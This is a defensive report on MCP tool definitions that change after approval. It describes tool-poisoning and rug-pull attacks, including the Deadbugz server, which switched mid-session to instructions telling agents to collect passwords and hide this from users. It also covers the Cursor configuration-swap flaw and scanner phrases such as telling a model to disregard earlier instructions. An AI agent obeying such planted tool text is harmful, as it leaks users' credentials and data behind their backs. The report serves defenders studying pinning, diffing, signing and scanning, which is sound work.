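Remote servers are a bigger obstacle. When the operator of a remote server changes a definition, the old text is lost unless someone has saved it, and there may be no package for a researcher to install later. According to Afsar, half of the servers in the registry were available only remotely by August 2026. Liu and colleagues contacted 1,869 remote servers every week for three months, but the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, and researchers can't record a server's definitions while it isn't responding.

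Source code could fill part of the gap. The *MCP-Eco* dataset (2026) combines 284,845 tool records with the history of actual and proposed code changes in related projects. Researchers might use it to trace a new definition back to the edit that produced it and to any discussion among the developers. This would work less well for remote servers, whose operators may run different code from what they publish.

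A proper record of definition changes would require someone to request the tool lists of many servers at regular intervals and save every response. Kraishan proposes that the registry store each version of a server's tool definitions. Even that would not capture every change in what tools do, since *ProbeID* (2026) found seven tools whose responses changed over 77 days while the recorded server versions stayed the same.

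### Searches for poisoned descriptions

Kraishan also scanned the public source code of 14,353 servers for poisoning. The scanner extracted tool definitions from the code and searched them for suspicious wording, such as orders to hide an action from the user or to read a password file before doing anything else. It found no matches, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.027%, or about one server in 3,700.

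That upper bound is too low, because the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Applying the same formula to those alone gives 0.09%, or about one repository in 1,100, which is still small.

Both bounds also depend on the scanner recognizing poisoned text. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand to see how often each type was correct, but this could not test its accuracy on poisoning because the scanner had flagged none. Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. None contained poisoning, but 120 files are too few to say much about something so rare.

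A scanner like this would miss instructions written in ordinary language. For example, a false statement about how another tool works could send the agent's data to the wrong place without containing a suspicious phrase. The scanner would also miss text that the server generates only at runtime, and text on a remote server that doesn't match the published code. Kraishan scanned one copy of each repository, so the scan would also miss a harmful definition that someone had added and later removed.

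The result is good evidence that crude poisoning, of the kind seen in demonstrations, is rare in the registry's public code. It provides little evidence about subtler poisoning or rug pulls.

The same scanner flagged serious but more mundane weaknesses in 11.1% of servers, most often because the server was open to the network without proper access controls. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates the true share at about 7.6%.

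These weaknesses were more common in servers with silent changes, whose odds of a serious finding were 2.96 times as high as those of other servers with several versions. If 10% of the servers without silent changes had a serious finding, this odds ratio would mean that about 25% of those with silent changes did, making them about 2.5 times as likely to have one.

Kraishan attributes the correlation to careless developers, who tend both to change their listings and to leave security holes. Server age might also play a part, because older servers had more findings and have had more time to change, and this comparison doesn't adjust for age. The correlation gives a reviewer a reason to look at a frequently changing server's security, but it isn't evidence that the changes were hostile.

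Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, searched four other directories, using data from mid-2025. Their filter looked for phrases that tell a model to disregard earlier instructions and for labels meant to grab its attention. They found six suspicious descriptions on the directory mcp.so. Four were in servers built to demonstrate the attack, and the other two appear to be from legitimate tools with risky wording.

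In one of those two, the description of a tool for listing emails included an instruction to finish by calling a second tool, which removed the emails from the inbox. The developer probably just wanted to keep the inbox tidy. But if the user had another server with a tool of the same name, the client might call the wrong one. An attack could be worded the same way, so a person has to judge what the developer intended.

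Across all four directories, Li and Gao's filter led to 18 servers, most of which were also demonstrations. Some directories link to the same code, so the 18 may include duplicates. They did not measure how many poisoned descriptions the filter missed, and like Kraishan's, it has trouble with ordinary language.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), written for the company Pillar Security, describes the clearest real attempt to use changing definitions in an attack. The attackers' server first offered two harmless text tools. After a client had connected and started using them, the server sent new text instructing the agent to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. Fogel saw the change on the running server and found the same behavior in its published code.

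Someone using a single GitHub account tried to spread the server by proposing changes to unrelated software projects, including 23 proposals within 74 minutes on August 10, 2026. Most would have added the server to a project's configuration. When Fogel checked, 19 proposals were closed, four were still open, and none had been accepted through GitHub's normal process. This was a real attack, but Fogel reports no victims, and no one has shown that it succeeded.

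The harmful text had been in the server's code from the start, so someone searching the code's history for an edited definition might have found none, even though the definitions the client received had changed. A single scan of the code could have caught the text, but a single check of the live tool list would not have.

No public source describes a confirmed case of a changed tool definition harming an identified user. The security vendor PolicyLayer looked for one and had found none by April 2026, and Fogel's report doesn't describe one either.

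Some accounts overstate how well documented such attacks are. For example, *MCPGuard* (2025) calls a malicious WhatsApp tool a "notable real-world example", but Invariant Labs, which disclosed the tool, had built it as a demonstration. Anyone counting incidents needs to check who ran the server and whether a real user lost anything.

The evidence is stronger for attacks through a server's code. Fogel reports that in 2025 a counterfeit package called postmark-mcp gained users before an update made it secretly copy their outgoing email. Another package began as a working command tool, then received an update that opened back doors on users' computers.

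ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which two servers claimed to check users' points on cryptocurrency exchanges. The servers, which the security company Apiiro discovered in November, didn't need an update to do harm. They installed malware as soon as the user's agent started them, before it had called any tool. Digital wallets linked to the malware have received about $49,900 since February, though some of that money may not have come from people who installed these servers.

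None of these three attacks depended on the wording of a tool definition. The harmful code would have run even if every tool description had been accurate, so these cases shouldn't count as tool poisoning, though news reports often describe all of them as attacks on MCP.

Attackers may prefer malicious code to poisoned definitions because it is more reliable. A malicious program on the user's computer can steal files whether or not a model follows the attacker's instructions. Remote servers normally can't access those files directly, so poisoned definitions could become more attractive to attackers as more servers run remotely.

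Harmful definitions are also harder to discover afterward than ordinary malware. Malware leaves files on a computer, and investigators can trace payments to a wallet. If a remote server sends a harmful definition for an hour and then restores the old one, the only evidence may be a strange argument in a call to another tool. Unless the client saved the definition, the victim can't show what the model read. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for malware.

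## Who reviews a change before the agent acts on it?

Who reviews a change depends on how the user connected the server. When a company connects a custom server to its ChatGPT workspace, an administrator has to accept a changed tool definition before the model sees it. In OpenAI's public directory, an automated scanner now makes that decision, though until at least the end of August 2026 every change needed a new review. In Anthropic's directory, developers can change a tool's text without asking Anthropic first. Coding tools such as VS Code and Claude Code ask the user to approve a server, but not later changes to its tool descriptions.

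Suppose the developer of the calendar server changes one sentence in a tool's description from "Use it before answering any question about the user's schedule" to "Use it before answering any question about the user's schedule, travel or contacts." The tool's name, schema, annotations and code stay the same. The developer may have made the change only because agents forget to check the calendar when someone asks about a trip. But the new sentence would also lead agents to call the server much more often, and the server would receive whatever they put in those queries.

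One of the developer's colleagues should review the edit first. OpenAI's developer guide *Optimize Metadata* recommends changing one field at a time, keeping a log of revisions, and showing reviewers the differences before deployment so they can catch ambiguous wording, but nothing enforces this advice. What happens after deployment depends on the platform.

| Where the user gets the server | What has to happen before the model reads the new sentence |
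|---|---|
| Custom server in a ChatGPT workspace | An administrator refreshes the tool list and publishes the update |
| OpenAI's directory, until at least August 31, 2026 | The developer submits a new version, OpenAI approves it, and the developer publishes it |
| OpenAI's directory, by November 2026 | OpenAI's automated checks pass it |
| Anthropic's directory | The developer deploys it |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, pinned tools | The agent's developer repackages and republishes the plugin |
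| Microsoft 365 Copilot, dynamic discovery | The developer deploys it |

### A custom server in ChatGPT

Once an administrator approves a custom server for a ChatGPT workspace, the model reads a stored copy of the server's tools and inputs, which OpenAI calls a "frozen" snapshot. If the calendar developer later deploys the new sentence, ChatGPT will keep using the old one until an administrator reviews and publishes the update.

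The administrator opens the app's settings and selects Refresh to see the change. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, ChatGPT then shows changes to existing tools as a diff, a comparison of the old and new text, where the words "travel or contacts" would be easy to spot. It leaves new tools off until someone turns them on. Business plan administrators can refresh the list too, but OpenAI describes the diff only among the Enterprise and Edu controls.

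ChatGPT doesn't alert administrators when an app needs a review, so the old sentence in the calendar edit could stay in use for months. The inputs haven't changed, so every call still works, and neither the users nor the administrator would have any reason to check. The delay does no harm if the new sentence was mainly meant to attract more calls, but if the developer was correcting a mistake, the agent will keep making it.

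A schema change is more likely to get noticed because it can break the tool. If the developer also renames the `query` parameter and the server stops accepting the old name, ChatGPT will keep sending `query`, and the calls can fail until an administrator refreshes the tools. Users see an error with no indication that an update is waiting. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *MCP App updates / notification*, Shay-NoodleSeed complained that after an update an app "simply stops working" and that users assume it is broken. The reply called this a known limitation and confirmed that users get no prompt and administrators no warning. A company that relies on custom servers should therefore refresh their tools on a schedule instead of waiting for complaints.

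The snapshot is also limited as a safeguard because it fixes the tool's definition but not the code that answers each call, which the server's operator can still change. Since May 2026, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT has also read instructions that a server supplies for all its tools, such as the order in which to use them. OpenAI mentions tools and inputs in its description of the workspace snapshot, but not these instructions. An administrator who wants to know about every change in what the model reads should ask the server's developer about the instructions separately.

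OpenAI leaves the judgment to the customer. Only administrators and owners can publish a custom server to the workspace, and OpenAI makes them responsible for checking that it is safe, even when another company built it. They know what their company uses its agent for, but they may be IT administrators who look after dozens of apps and have no particular skill in predicting how a model will respond to the wording of a tool definition.

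### OpenAI's directory before the change

OpenAI used to apply a similar lock to the public directory, where OpenAI reviewed changes instead of an administrator. *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a thread on the same forum, quotes a rule that a published app's "tool names, signatures, and descriptions are locked for safety". The developer had to resubmit the app to change any of them.

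In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez described an edit almost exactly like the calendar one. After a plugin was approved, jbrodriguez made "a small change to one tool description", but ChatGPT didn't pick it up, even after the plugin was reconnected and reinstalled. The reply explained that this was expected because ChatGPT was using the reviewed snapshot. The developer had to create a new draft version, scan the server again, submit the draft, and publish it after approval.

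OpenAI's review of an update to a ChatGPT app may take weeks. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a developer reported waiting about two weeks for approval of an update with new tools and a revised schema. During that time, ChatGPT kept using the old definitions. Someone replying on OpenAI's behalf said that submissions had increased greatly and estimated that extra review capacity would be fully in place in another two to three weeks. The usual delay is unknown, because this is one developer's report from a busy period and OpenAI gives no estimates of review times.

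Another developer in that thread wanted to change only the descriptions, "to improve the hook" and make the tools easier for ChatGPT to recognize. Wang's experiments suggest that such an edit can greatly change how often a model picks a tool. The lock gave OpenAI a chance to review the edit before it took effect.

The lock was awkward for developers because it covered the text but not the server. Calls still went to the live server, so new code took effect immediately. If developers updated the server before submitting a new version, they were in effect releasing part of it without approval, but if they waited, reviewers would see a server that didn't match the submission. To address this, *Plugins*, OpenAI's full plugin documentation, told developers to make every change backward compatible by adding new tools and fields alongside the old ones and keeping the old ones available even after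 publishing the new version. OpenAI did not support breaking changes to a published plugin, such as removing or renaming a tool.

Backward compatibility is standard practice for companies that run public APIs, but it was a burden for smaller developers. One participant in the first thread thought that running several versions of a server at once would be almost impossible for most teams. In *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission*, a team wanted to switch its server to the connection method that MCP now recommends, but was afraid this would break the published app before OpenAI had approved the new version.

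Developers in the thread about updates also found that, despite the snapshots, ChatGPT was loading new versions of their apps' interface files before approval. The person replying for OpenAI confirmed a bug and later announced a fix, but another developer then reported that the problem persisted. These files control what the user sees on screen, and nobody in the thread reported that unapproved tool descriptions had reached the model. Still, a platform that promises to serve only reviewed material has to check that it does.

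### When OpenAI switched to automatic updates

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI's *Submit plugins* required a new reviewed version for any change to a published snapshot. OpenAI's August 31 documentation contained the same rule and described the reviewed text as "locked for safety". By November, its review requirements stated that tool updates no longer needed a new plugin version.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced the switch prominently. Its plugin changelog, which has entries up to August 2026, doesn't mention it. *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a redesigned submission process with clearer feedback that OpenAI presented at its developer conference on September 29. The conference is a plausible date for the switch, but the report doesn't mention automatic tool updates, so the date is unconfirmed.

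A company that assessed ChatGPT's directory in the summer may therefore have approved it based on a rule that no longer exists. The old rule still appears in forum answers, where readers could easily mistake it for the current one.

### How the scanner handles the edit

OpenAI now scans each published server daily, and its *Upload and submit your plugin* says developers can request another scan as soon as they deploy a change. The scan fetches the server's tools and compares them with the published definitions. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the comparison includes descriptions, schemas and annotations, so it would find the new calendar sentence even though nothing else had changed.

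If the new sentence passes automated checks, it replaces the old one without any action from the developer. If the checks flag it, OpenAI holds the update and ChatGPT keeps using the old sentence. The developer can see both versions and the reason for the flag. A check that doesn't finish doesn't count as a pass, even if it has found nothing wrong.

OpenAI keeps a new tool unavailable until it passes, but removes a deleted tool from the published list as soon as a scan finds it missing. Each tool can pass or fail on its own, so the developer can end up with a combination of definitions that nobody planned or tested. For example, if the developer rewrites the calendar search description, adds a tool for creating events and deletes one for archiving them, users might get the new tool and lose the archive tool while the agent still reads the old search description.

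The server's code still changes immediately, before any scan can find or approve the new definition. OpenAI asks developers to keep the server compatible with the live definition, and to roll back a deployment that breaks compatibility instead of waiting for a review. The old rule had the same problem, but a daily scan should usually make the delay between the code change and the new definition's approval much shorter.

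A person at OpenAI may never read the calendar sentence. When a developer first submits a plugin, a review team tests it on cases the developer supplies and can also consider the automated findings. For tool updates after publication, the documentation describes human review only when the developer appeals a finding. A change that the scanner wrongly passes therefore goes live without human review, though OpenAI may investigate the plugin later if users report it.

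Appealing can also delay other changes, because the review team considers all the held tool changes from a scan together and OpenAI pauses automatic updates until the appeal is over. A developer who is sure that the calendar sentence is harmless might still delete "travel or contacts" to get an unrelated correction out sooner.

In OpenAI's system, the model gets the stored definition that passed the scanner's checks, so a server can't show the scanner harmless text and then send different text to users. This is an advantage over a scanner that someone runs separately from the agent, like Bharti's, which can end up checking text that is already out of date. In an attack like Deadbugz, where a server changed its tool text after a client connected, the new text would have to pass the checks before it reached the model. But the stored definition doesn't restrict what the server returns when the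 agent calls a tool, and a hostile operator could put instructions in those results.

OpenAI also limits moves to a different host under the same name, which the official MCP registry allows. Under the review requirements for OpenAI's directory, a developer can't make this change through an ordinary update and must submit a new plugin for a full review.

### What the scanner is supposed to look for

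OpenAI's documentation of August 31 prohibits descriptions that recommend "overly broad triggering" beyond what the user intends and what the plugin is for. The second half of the text added in the calendar edit looks like a violation, because a question about a contact's phone number probably doesn't concern the calendar, though one about the user's travel plans may well do so.

The same guidelines prohibit promotional tool names such as `best` and `official`, and descriptions that favor or disparage other plugins or try to influence the model to select one plugin's tools over another's. Applied strictly, these rules would exclude much of the praise that Wang tested. But part of the purpose of every good description is to influence which tool a model selects, so a scanner has to distinguish helping the model choose from advertising.

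OpenAI doesn't publish how often its checks catch a harmful edit or hold a harmless one. It also doesn't explain how the checks work, which is understandable because a detailed explanation would help attackers. But without error rates from OpenAI or an outside tester, nobody else can tell whether the scanner assesses the calendar sentence more accurately than the reviewers did.

### Anthropic's directory

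A developer whose server is listed in Anthropic's directory can make the calendar edit by deploying it to the server. Anthropic tells developers that they don't need to resubmit a listed server to add, change or remove tools. Its instructions don't mention a stored copy of the old description or a check that the new one must pass first.

Anthropic and OpenAI both review public directory listings more strictly than tool descriptions, though the descriptions have more influence on the agent. At Anthropic, a reviewer has to approve edits to the tool names shown on a server's directory page, but the developer needs no approval to rewrite the descriptions that Claude reads. The gap is smaller at OpenAI, where changes to a plugin's public listing now go through a new review, while a scanner checks the tool descriptions.

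Anthropic's rules for plugins show that it could do this differently. A plugin in its directory is a package of files that can include skills, commands and connections to servers. When a developer publishes a new commit (a saved set of changes), the directory runs the same validation and security scan as for the first submission. If the new version fails or needs a reviewer to look at it, users keep getting the previous one. These checks would catch an edit to instructions stored in the plugin's own files. But the calendar description comes from a remote server, so the developer can change it without a new commit.

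Anthropic has strict rules about what a description may contain. Its checklist for connector developers tells them to describe what a tool does and not to tell Claude how to behave. Anthropic rejects descriptions that:

- tell Claude to call outside software or tools that the user didn't ask for
- interfere with Claude's use of other tools
- direct Claude to fetch instructions about its behavior from somewhere else
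- contain hidden, disguised or encoded instructions
- try to override system instructions, promote products or services, or direct Claude in ways unrelated to the tool's function

These criteria would cover both of Invariant Labs' demonstrations, but they are harder to apply to the calendar edit. The directory policy requires a developer to state when Claude should use a tool, so "Use it before answering any question about the user's schedule" is acceptable even though it is phrased as a command. The policy also calls for "narrow, unambiguous natural language", and a description that directs every question about contacts to a calendar tool isn't narrow. A reviewer could reasonably reject the edit, but the developer doesn't have to submit it for review.

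The first check may also be fully automatic. When a developer submits a server, Anthropic scans it for compliance with the policy and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. Servers that seem especially useful may get a slower "Verified" review, in which people test every tool. Servers with either label must meet the same standards, and their tools run the same way. A Verified label means that people once tested the tools, but Anthropic's documentation doesn't state that a server loses the label or gets retested when a description changes.

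Anthropic says in its directory policy that it conducts "both initial and ongoing reviews" and may require developers to fix problems to stay listed. The policy doesn't state whether the ongoing reviews include a fresh scan of every server's tool text, how often they happen, or whether a change triggers one. They could be frequent and effective, but even a daily review would come after deployment, when Claude could already have acted on the new sentence.

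### Copilot and Windows

Microsoft has also made it easier for tool definitions to change. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a plugin used to carry a fixed copy of its tools' descriptions, so the developer had to repackage, revalidate and republish it whenever the server changed. *Dynamic Tool Discovery for MCP Plugins* (Levert, 2026) describes an alternative, introduced in July, in which Copilot gets the current tools from the server while the agent is running. The calendar edit could then reach the model without a new package.

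The choice matters most when one company builds the agent and another runs the server. The developer may have tested the agent carefully with the old calendar description, but dynamic discovery lets the calendar company change that description without involving the developer.

Microsoft proposed stricter rules for Windows itself. The security requirements it proposed for MCP servers on Windows in May 2025 included signed code and a ban on changing tool definitions at runtime. Under that ban, the calendar developer would have to put the new sentence in an updated, signed package. A signature shows who published the text and allows it to be revoked later, but it doesn't show that anyone has judged the text safe.

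### What coding tools ask the user to approve

Coding tools often read their list of servers from a configuration file in the project folder. Everyone on the project shares the file, so a colleague's edit can change what runs on another person's computer. A flaw in Cursor showed the risk of letting such an edit take effect without approval.

In versions up to 1.2.4, Cursor asked users to approve a server the first time it appeared in the configuration, and that approval stayed valid even if someone later changed the command behind the server's name. An attacker who could edit the shared configuration file could wait until a colleague had approved a harmless server, then replace it with a harmful program that Cursor would run without asking again. The security company Check Point reported the flaw (CVE-2025-54136) in July 2025. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released at the end of that month,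 by asking for approval again whenever the configuration changes.

The fix wouldn't affect the calendar edit. The configuration file contains the server's address or the command that starts it, but the server sends the tool descriptions once it is running. The developer can rewrite every description without changing the file, so Cursor has no configuration change to prompt the user about.

Other coding tools have similar approval rules. According to Microsoft's documentation, VS Code asks users to confirm that they trust a server when they first start it or change its configuration. Claude Code asks for approval before it uses a server from a project's shared configuration file. According to its documentation, it can also refresh a server's tools when the server sends a notification of a change, without the user reconnecting. This avoids the problem of outdated tools that a user reported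 on Cursor's forum, but it also means that a new description can arrive mid-session under an approval the user gave earlier.

Asking developers to approve every changed description wouldn't necessarily be better. A developer with ten servers might see several prompts a week, most of them for corrected typos, and soon approve them without reading. The prompt would need to show the changed words and, ideally, appear only when the change could matter.

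### Official advice

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, recommends against silent updates. In its December 2025 list of the top ten risks for AI agents, it advises organizations to pin tools and configurations to fingerprints of their contents. It also recommends releasing changes in stages and rolling them back automatically if a fingerprint or the agent's behavior changes unexpectedly. A company following this advice would try the calendar sentence with a few users before giving it to everyone.

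An organization that follows this advice and shares the US National Security Agency's concern about agents calling new tools at runtime could reasonably turn off automatic updates where the platform allows it. ChatGPT allows this for custom servers, where the snapshot is the default, and Copilot allows it with pinned tools.

The MCP project asks for less. Its security advice requires clients that install local servers with one click to show the user the exact command and get consent before running it. This would help with the kind of change Cursor missed, but the protocol doesn't require the same for a new description. The maintainers say the application should review the agent's calls. For the calendar edit, that review would show a calendar search during a conversation about someone's phone number. The user might find the search odd but couldn't tell that a new sentence had caused it.

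### Waiting for a reviewer or relying on a scanner

There are good reasons to accept updates automatically, even with the risk of attacks. Most edits are ordinary maintenance, and many tool descriptions need it. If a description gives a parameter the wrong meaning, a two-week review means two more weeks of wrong calls. Delay can also be dangerous. If a tool that deletes events is wrongly labeled read-only, a client may run it without asking the user. Even after the developer finds the mistake, a locked snapshot keeps the wrong label in place until somebody approves the correction.

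Human review would also be a lot of work, since popular servers can change several tools in one update. Someone reviewing every change to thousands of servers would probably fall behind, as OpenAI's team did, or start skimming, while a scanner can at least check every word. Even a careful reviewer might misjudge the calendar sentence, because it is hard to predict from the text of an edit how a model will respond.

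But automatic approval makes users depend on a scanner whose accuracy they can't check. The public attempts to scan for tool poisoning had trouble with instructions written in ordinary language, and the calendar edit is written that way. OpenAI's checks may be much better, since the company could have a capable model read each change in context. The new rule also helps a patient attacker, who could submit a harmless plugin, pass the full review, and then make a harmful edit that only has to pass the automated checks. Under the old rule, the edit would also have gone through a new review.

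Under Anthropic's rule, updates take effect automatically, without a check beforehand. Corrections can reach users immediately, and developers don't have to support an old and a new description at the same time. But users have to rely on the developer's honesty, the security of the developer's server, and the model's resistance to planted instructions. Anthropic's recent models resisted such instructions very well in the framework study, so the rule is more defensible for Claude than for a model that is easier to mislead. That resistance helps less with the calendar edit, because a model that resists attacks should still follow reasonable advice on when to use a tool, and the new sentence looks like reasonable advice.

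A platform could also treat edits differently according to what they change. Spelling corrections could go live after a scan, while a person could review edits that mention other tools, widen the range of requests a tool's description covers, or change a label from destructive to read-only. OpenAI already has most of what this requires, because it compares each definition with the last approved one and can hold a single tool's update while letting others through. Under such a rule, the calendar sentence would go to a reviewer, who could ask the developer why a calendar needs to answer questions about contacts.

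## What do pinning and diffing catch, and what do they miss?

Pinning reliably detects that a tool definition has changed since someone approved it, if the fingerprint covers every part that matters. A diff then shows a reviewer which words changed. Neither shows whether the change is harmful, whether the original definition was safe, or whether the server's code still does the same thing. In one study, 7 of 59 real tools began giving different responses within eleven weeks, even though the researchers had kept the server versions the same.

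### How pinning works

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a longer text. The same text always gives the same string, and in practice any change to the text gives a different one. A client can use this to check definitions in six steps:

1. Fetch the full definition of every tool the server offers, including every page of a long list.
2. Put each definition in a standard form, so that meaningless differences, such as the order of the fields, don't affect the result.
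3. Compute a fingerprint of each definition.
4. Show the definitions to a person and store the fingerprints once that person approves them.
5. On every later fetch, compute the fingerprints again and compare them with the stored ones before anything reaches the model.
6. If a fingerprint doesn't match, withhold the tool or ask someone to approve the new definition.

The code for this is short. Vercel's AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, includes one function that fingerprints tools and another that compares two sets of fingerprints. The source code, published by the security company Socket, sorts the fields of each definition alphabetically, computes a fingerprint with the standard SHA-256 algorithm, and lists added, removed and changed tools. It sorts fields but not lists, so if someone reorders the list of required parameters, it reports the tool as changed even though the meaning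 is the same.

According to AI SDK's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the application has to store the fingerprints and decide what to do about a mismatch. It should also store the approved text, because the text can't be recovered from a fingerprint. An application that kept only fingerprints could report that `search_calendar` had changed, but couldn't show a diff. Storing the old definition also lets the application keep giving it to the model until someone accepts the new one, as ChatGPT does with custom servers.

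Whether a client catches a change also depends on when it compares fingerprints. In the Deadbugz attack, the hostile text arrived mid-session, so a client that compared fingerprints only at startup would have missed it.

*We built the security layer MCP always needed* (Trail of Bits, 2025) introduces mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between the client and the server and makes the comparison hard to skip. It blocks a new server until the user has reviewed it. If a tool's description or parameters change later, the program withholds that tool but leaves the approved ones available. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. The program uses the same protocol as any MCP server, so it works with existing clients and servers unchanged.

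### What the fingerprint has to cover

A change to any part that the fingerprint leaves out will pass unnoticed.

| Part | Example of a change that a reviewer should see |
|---|---|
| Name | A tool takes the name of one that the agent already trusts |
| Description | A new sentence widens the range of questions for which the agent calls the tool |
| Input schema, with all parameter explanations | A tool that could only fetch data also accepts DELETE |
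| Annotations | A tool that deletes events gets a read-only label |
| Server-wide instructions | A new rule tells the model in which order to use the tools |

Pinning and diffing need to cover the descriptions nested inside a schema as well as its types and names. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that these descriptions can contain any text and that the model reads them.

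Published pinning and diffing tools differ in what they cover. ai-tool-guard, another code library, fingerprints a tool by hashing its schema, according to the *MCP* page of its documentation. Anyone using such a library should test whether editing only a tool's description changes the fingerprint, because such edits are common.

The AI SDK's fingerprint covers a tool's description, schema and title. The SDK stores each fingerprint under the tool's name, so a renamed tool shows up as one removed and one added. The fingerprint leaves out annotations, but a sample approval policy on the same documentation page lets tools run without a prompt if the server labels them read-only. If the server's developer puts that label on `delete_events`, the fingerprint stays the same, and under the sample policy the tool can now delete events without a prompt. The documentation warns that annotations are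 untrusted and recommends combining them with firmer controls, but a developer who copied the fingerprinting and policy samples unchanged would have this gap.

Fingerprinting each tool separately also misses changes in the order of the list. Wang found that position can strongly affect which of two similar tools a model picks, so a client also needs to fingerprint the whole list to catch every change in what the model reads.

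### A harmless two-line diff

Suppose the calendar tool's developer adds three words to the explanation of the `from_date` parameter. After the fingerprint fails to match, the client shows the reviewer this diff:

```diff
- "description": "First day to search, as YYYY-MM-DD"
+ "description": "First day to search, as YYYY-MM-DD. Defaults to today."
```

The edit contains no command and mentions no other tool, and the developer probably meant it as a clarification. But the diff doesn't show whether the note is true, so the reviewer has to ask the developer or try the tool. If the server does start from today when the date is missing, the note helps the model supply an earlier date for a question like "When did I last see the dentist?" If the server searches the whole calendar by default, the model may leave the date out and mistake an old appointment for an upcoming one.

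The developer ernestprovo23 documents a pinning tool that reports different kinds of change separately and gives each a severity. For example, it detects when a schema has become looser because a required field is gone or the list of allowed values has grown. A program can find these changes by comparing the two schemas with fixed rules, but no such rule can decide whether a new sentence in a description is good advice, and the documentation leaves that decision to the person who reads the diff.

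The reviewer also has to see exactly what the model will receive. A shortened description or a summary could omit an important sentence. Some text contains control sequences that hide words in a terminal, although the model still receives those words. During a review, Trail of Bits' program replaces the character that starts such a sequence with the visible letters "ESC". If a client adds a prefix to tool names or otherwise rewrites a definition, the reviewer should see the rewritten version.

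### Signed definitions

A pin shows that a definition matches the one someone approved, but not who wrote it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding digital signatures to MCP so that clients can check who wrote a definition. The developer would sign each definition with a secret key, and the client would check the signature with the matching public key. Someone without the secret key could copy a trusted tool's name and description but couldn't produce a valid signature.

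Each definition would also have a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, and any change would require a new signed version. The client would first check the signature, then compare the definition with the one the user last approved. It would ask the user for approval again if the version was newer, or if the content had changed under the same version number. If the server offered an older version, the client would allow it, warn the user or block it, depending on the client's policy.

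Signatures are most useful when a user first connects a server, because a pin has no earlier version to compare against. They are less useful if the developer is dishonest, sells the tool to someone who is, or has the signing key stolen, because a hostile definition would then have a valid signature. The user would still be asked to approve the new version, so protection would again depend on someone reading it.

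Bhatt and colleagues also tried to cover changes on the server by allowing a definition to include a fingerprint of the tool's API contract, which formally specifies the requests the underlying service accepts and what it returns. Adding a new type of request would change the contract and therefore the definition. However, the developer can change the code without changing the contract. The paper's example of a rug pull is a wallpaper tool that starts uploading the user's financial documents while its version number stays the same. If its published contract also stayed the same, the signature check would find nothing wrong. Permissions that restrict the tool's access to files could still stop the theft.

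The paper presents a design with sample code and a security analysis but no experiment, so it doesn't show how well the scheme works or how users respond to its prompts. The scheme would also require developers to manage signing keys and clients to know which public keys to trust. Trail of Bits considered the proposal a potentially lasting solution if enough of the industry adopted it, but built its own program to work without anyone's cooperation.

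### What scanners add

A scanner checks a definition for signs of danger, so unlike a pin, it can help with a definition that nobody has approved yet. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes a program that looks for planted instructions and also pins tools by their fingerprints. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defenses, Cisco's scanner combines fixed rules with an analysis of meaning, while MCP-Shield looks for hidden instructions and for text that interferes with other tools.

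Fixed rules do badly when an instruction uses ordinary words. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner using only its pattern rules, without its optional language-model analysis, on 1,871 sessions in which an agent used an MCP server. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the other 1,140, so an alarm was about as likely without a successful attack as with one.

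The comparison is a little unfair to the scanner. The second group seems to include sessions with a tampered server whose attack never took effect, and flagging one of those wouldn't really be a false alarm. Also, 52 of the 82 harmful test servers differed from the originals only in their code, so even a perfect check of definitions could have distinguished at most 30 from their harmless versions. But the scanner's rules also missed definitions containing planted instructions, because the rules matched particular phrases from published attacks and the test servers' instructions were worded differently.

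A language model can recognize a demand however it is phrased, but it may also flag tools that are merely powerful. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested a Cisco product that used a language model as a judge. The product labeled legitimate tools unsafe because of the capabilities in their descriptions, and it missed real security flaws in the code, which it hadn't read. Those flaws were programming mistakes, not planted instructions, so the result shows more about the limits of descriptions as evidence than about how well the judge detects poisoning.

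Ordinary usage advice also causes false alarms, since it is often phrased as a command. In Li and Gao's search, five of the suspicious servers had descriptions with instructions for the model to use another tool, apparently because their developers hadn't realized this could cause confusion. Kraishan had to write exceptions for defensive wording, such as a warning never to treat some text as an instruction, because a simple rule would flag it as an attack.

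False alarms can outnumber correct ones when poisoning is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tools have poisoned definitions, and a scanner catches 90% of those and flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would raise 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so about one alarm in 23 would point to a poisoned definition.

Manual checks suggest that this is a practical problem. For *MalTool* (2026), two researchers read the code and descriptions of 200 real tools that a combined scanner had flagged, and found no explicit malicious behavior in any of them. In the same study, the antivirus service VirusTotal flagged none of the harmless tools but missed nearly all the malicious ones. Kraishan checked scanner findings by hand, none of them about tool poisoning, and found that 56% were correct. The share ranged from 93% for software dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for command injection, where a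 reviewer has to trace how the code uses a value.

A scanner can therefore help a reviewer decide what to read first, but its result alone is weak evidence about whether a definition is safe, whether or not it raises an alarm.

### When the approved definition was already bad

Pinning protects whatever the user approved, including a poisoned definition. If a new calendar server's tool definition contains a planted instruction and the user approves the definition without reading it, it will match in every later comparison. The client may report that the tool is unchanged, which the user could mistake for a sign that it is safe.

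A pin preserves honest mistakes in the same way, and raises an alarm when the developer corrects them.

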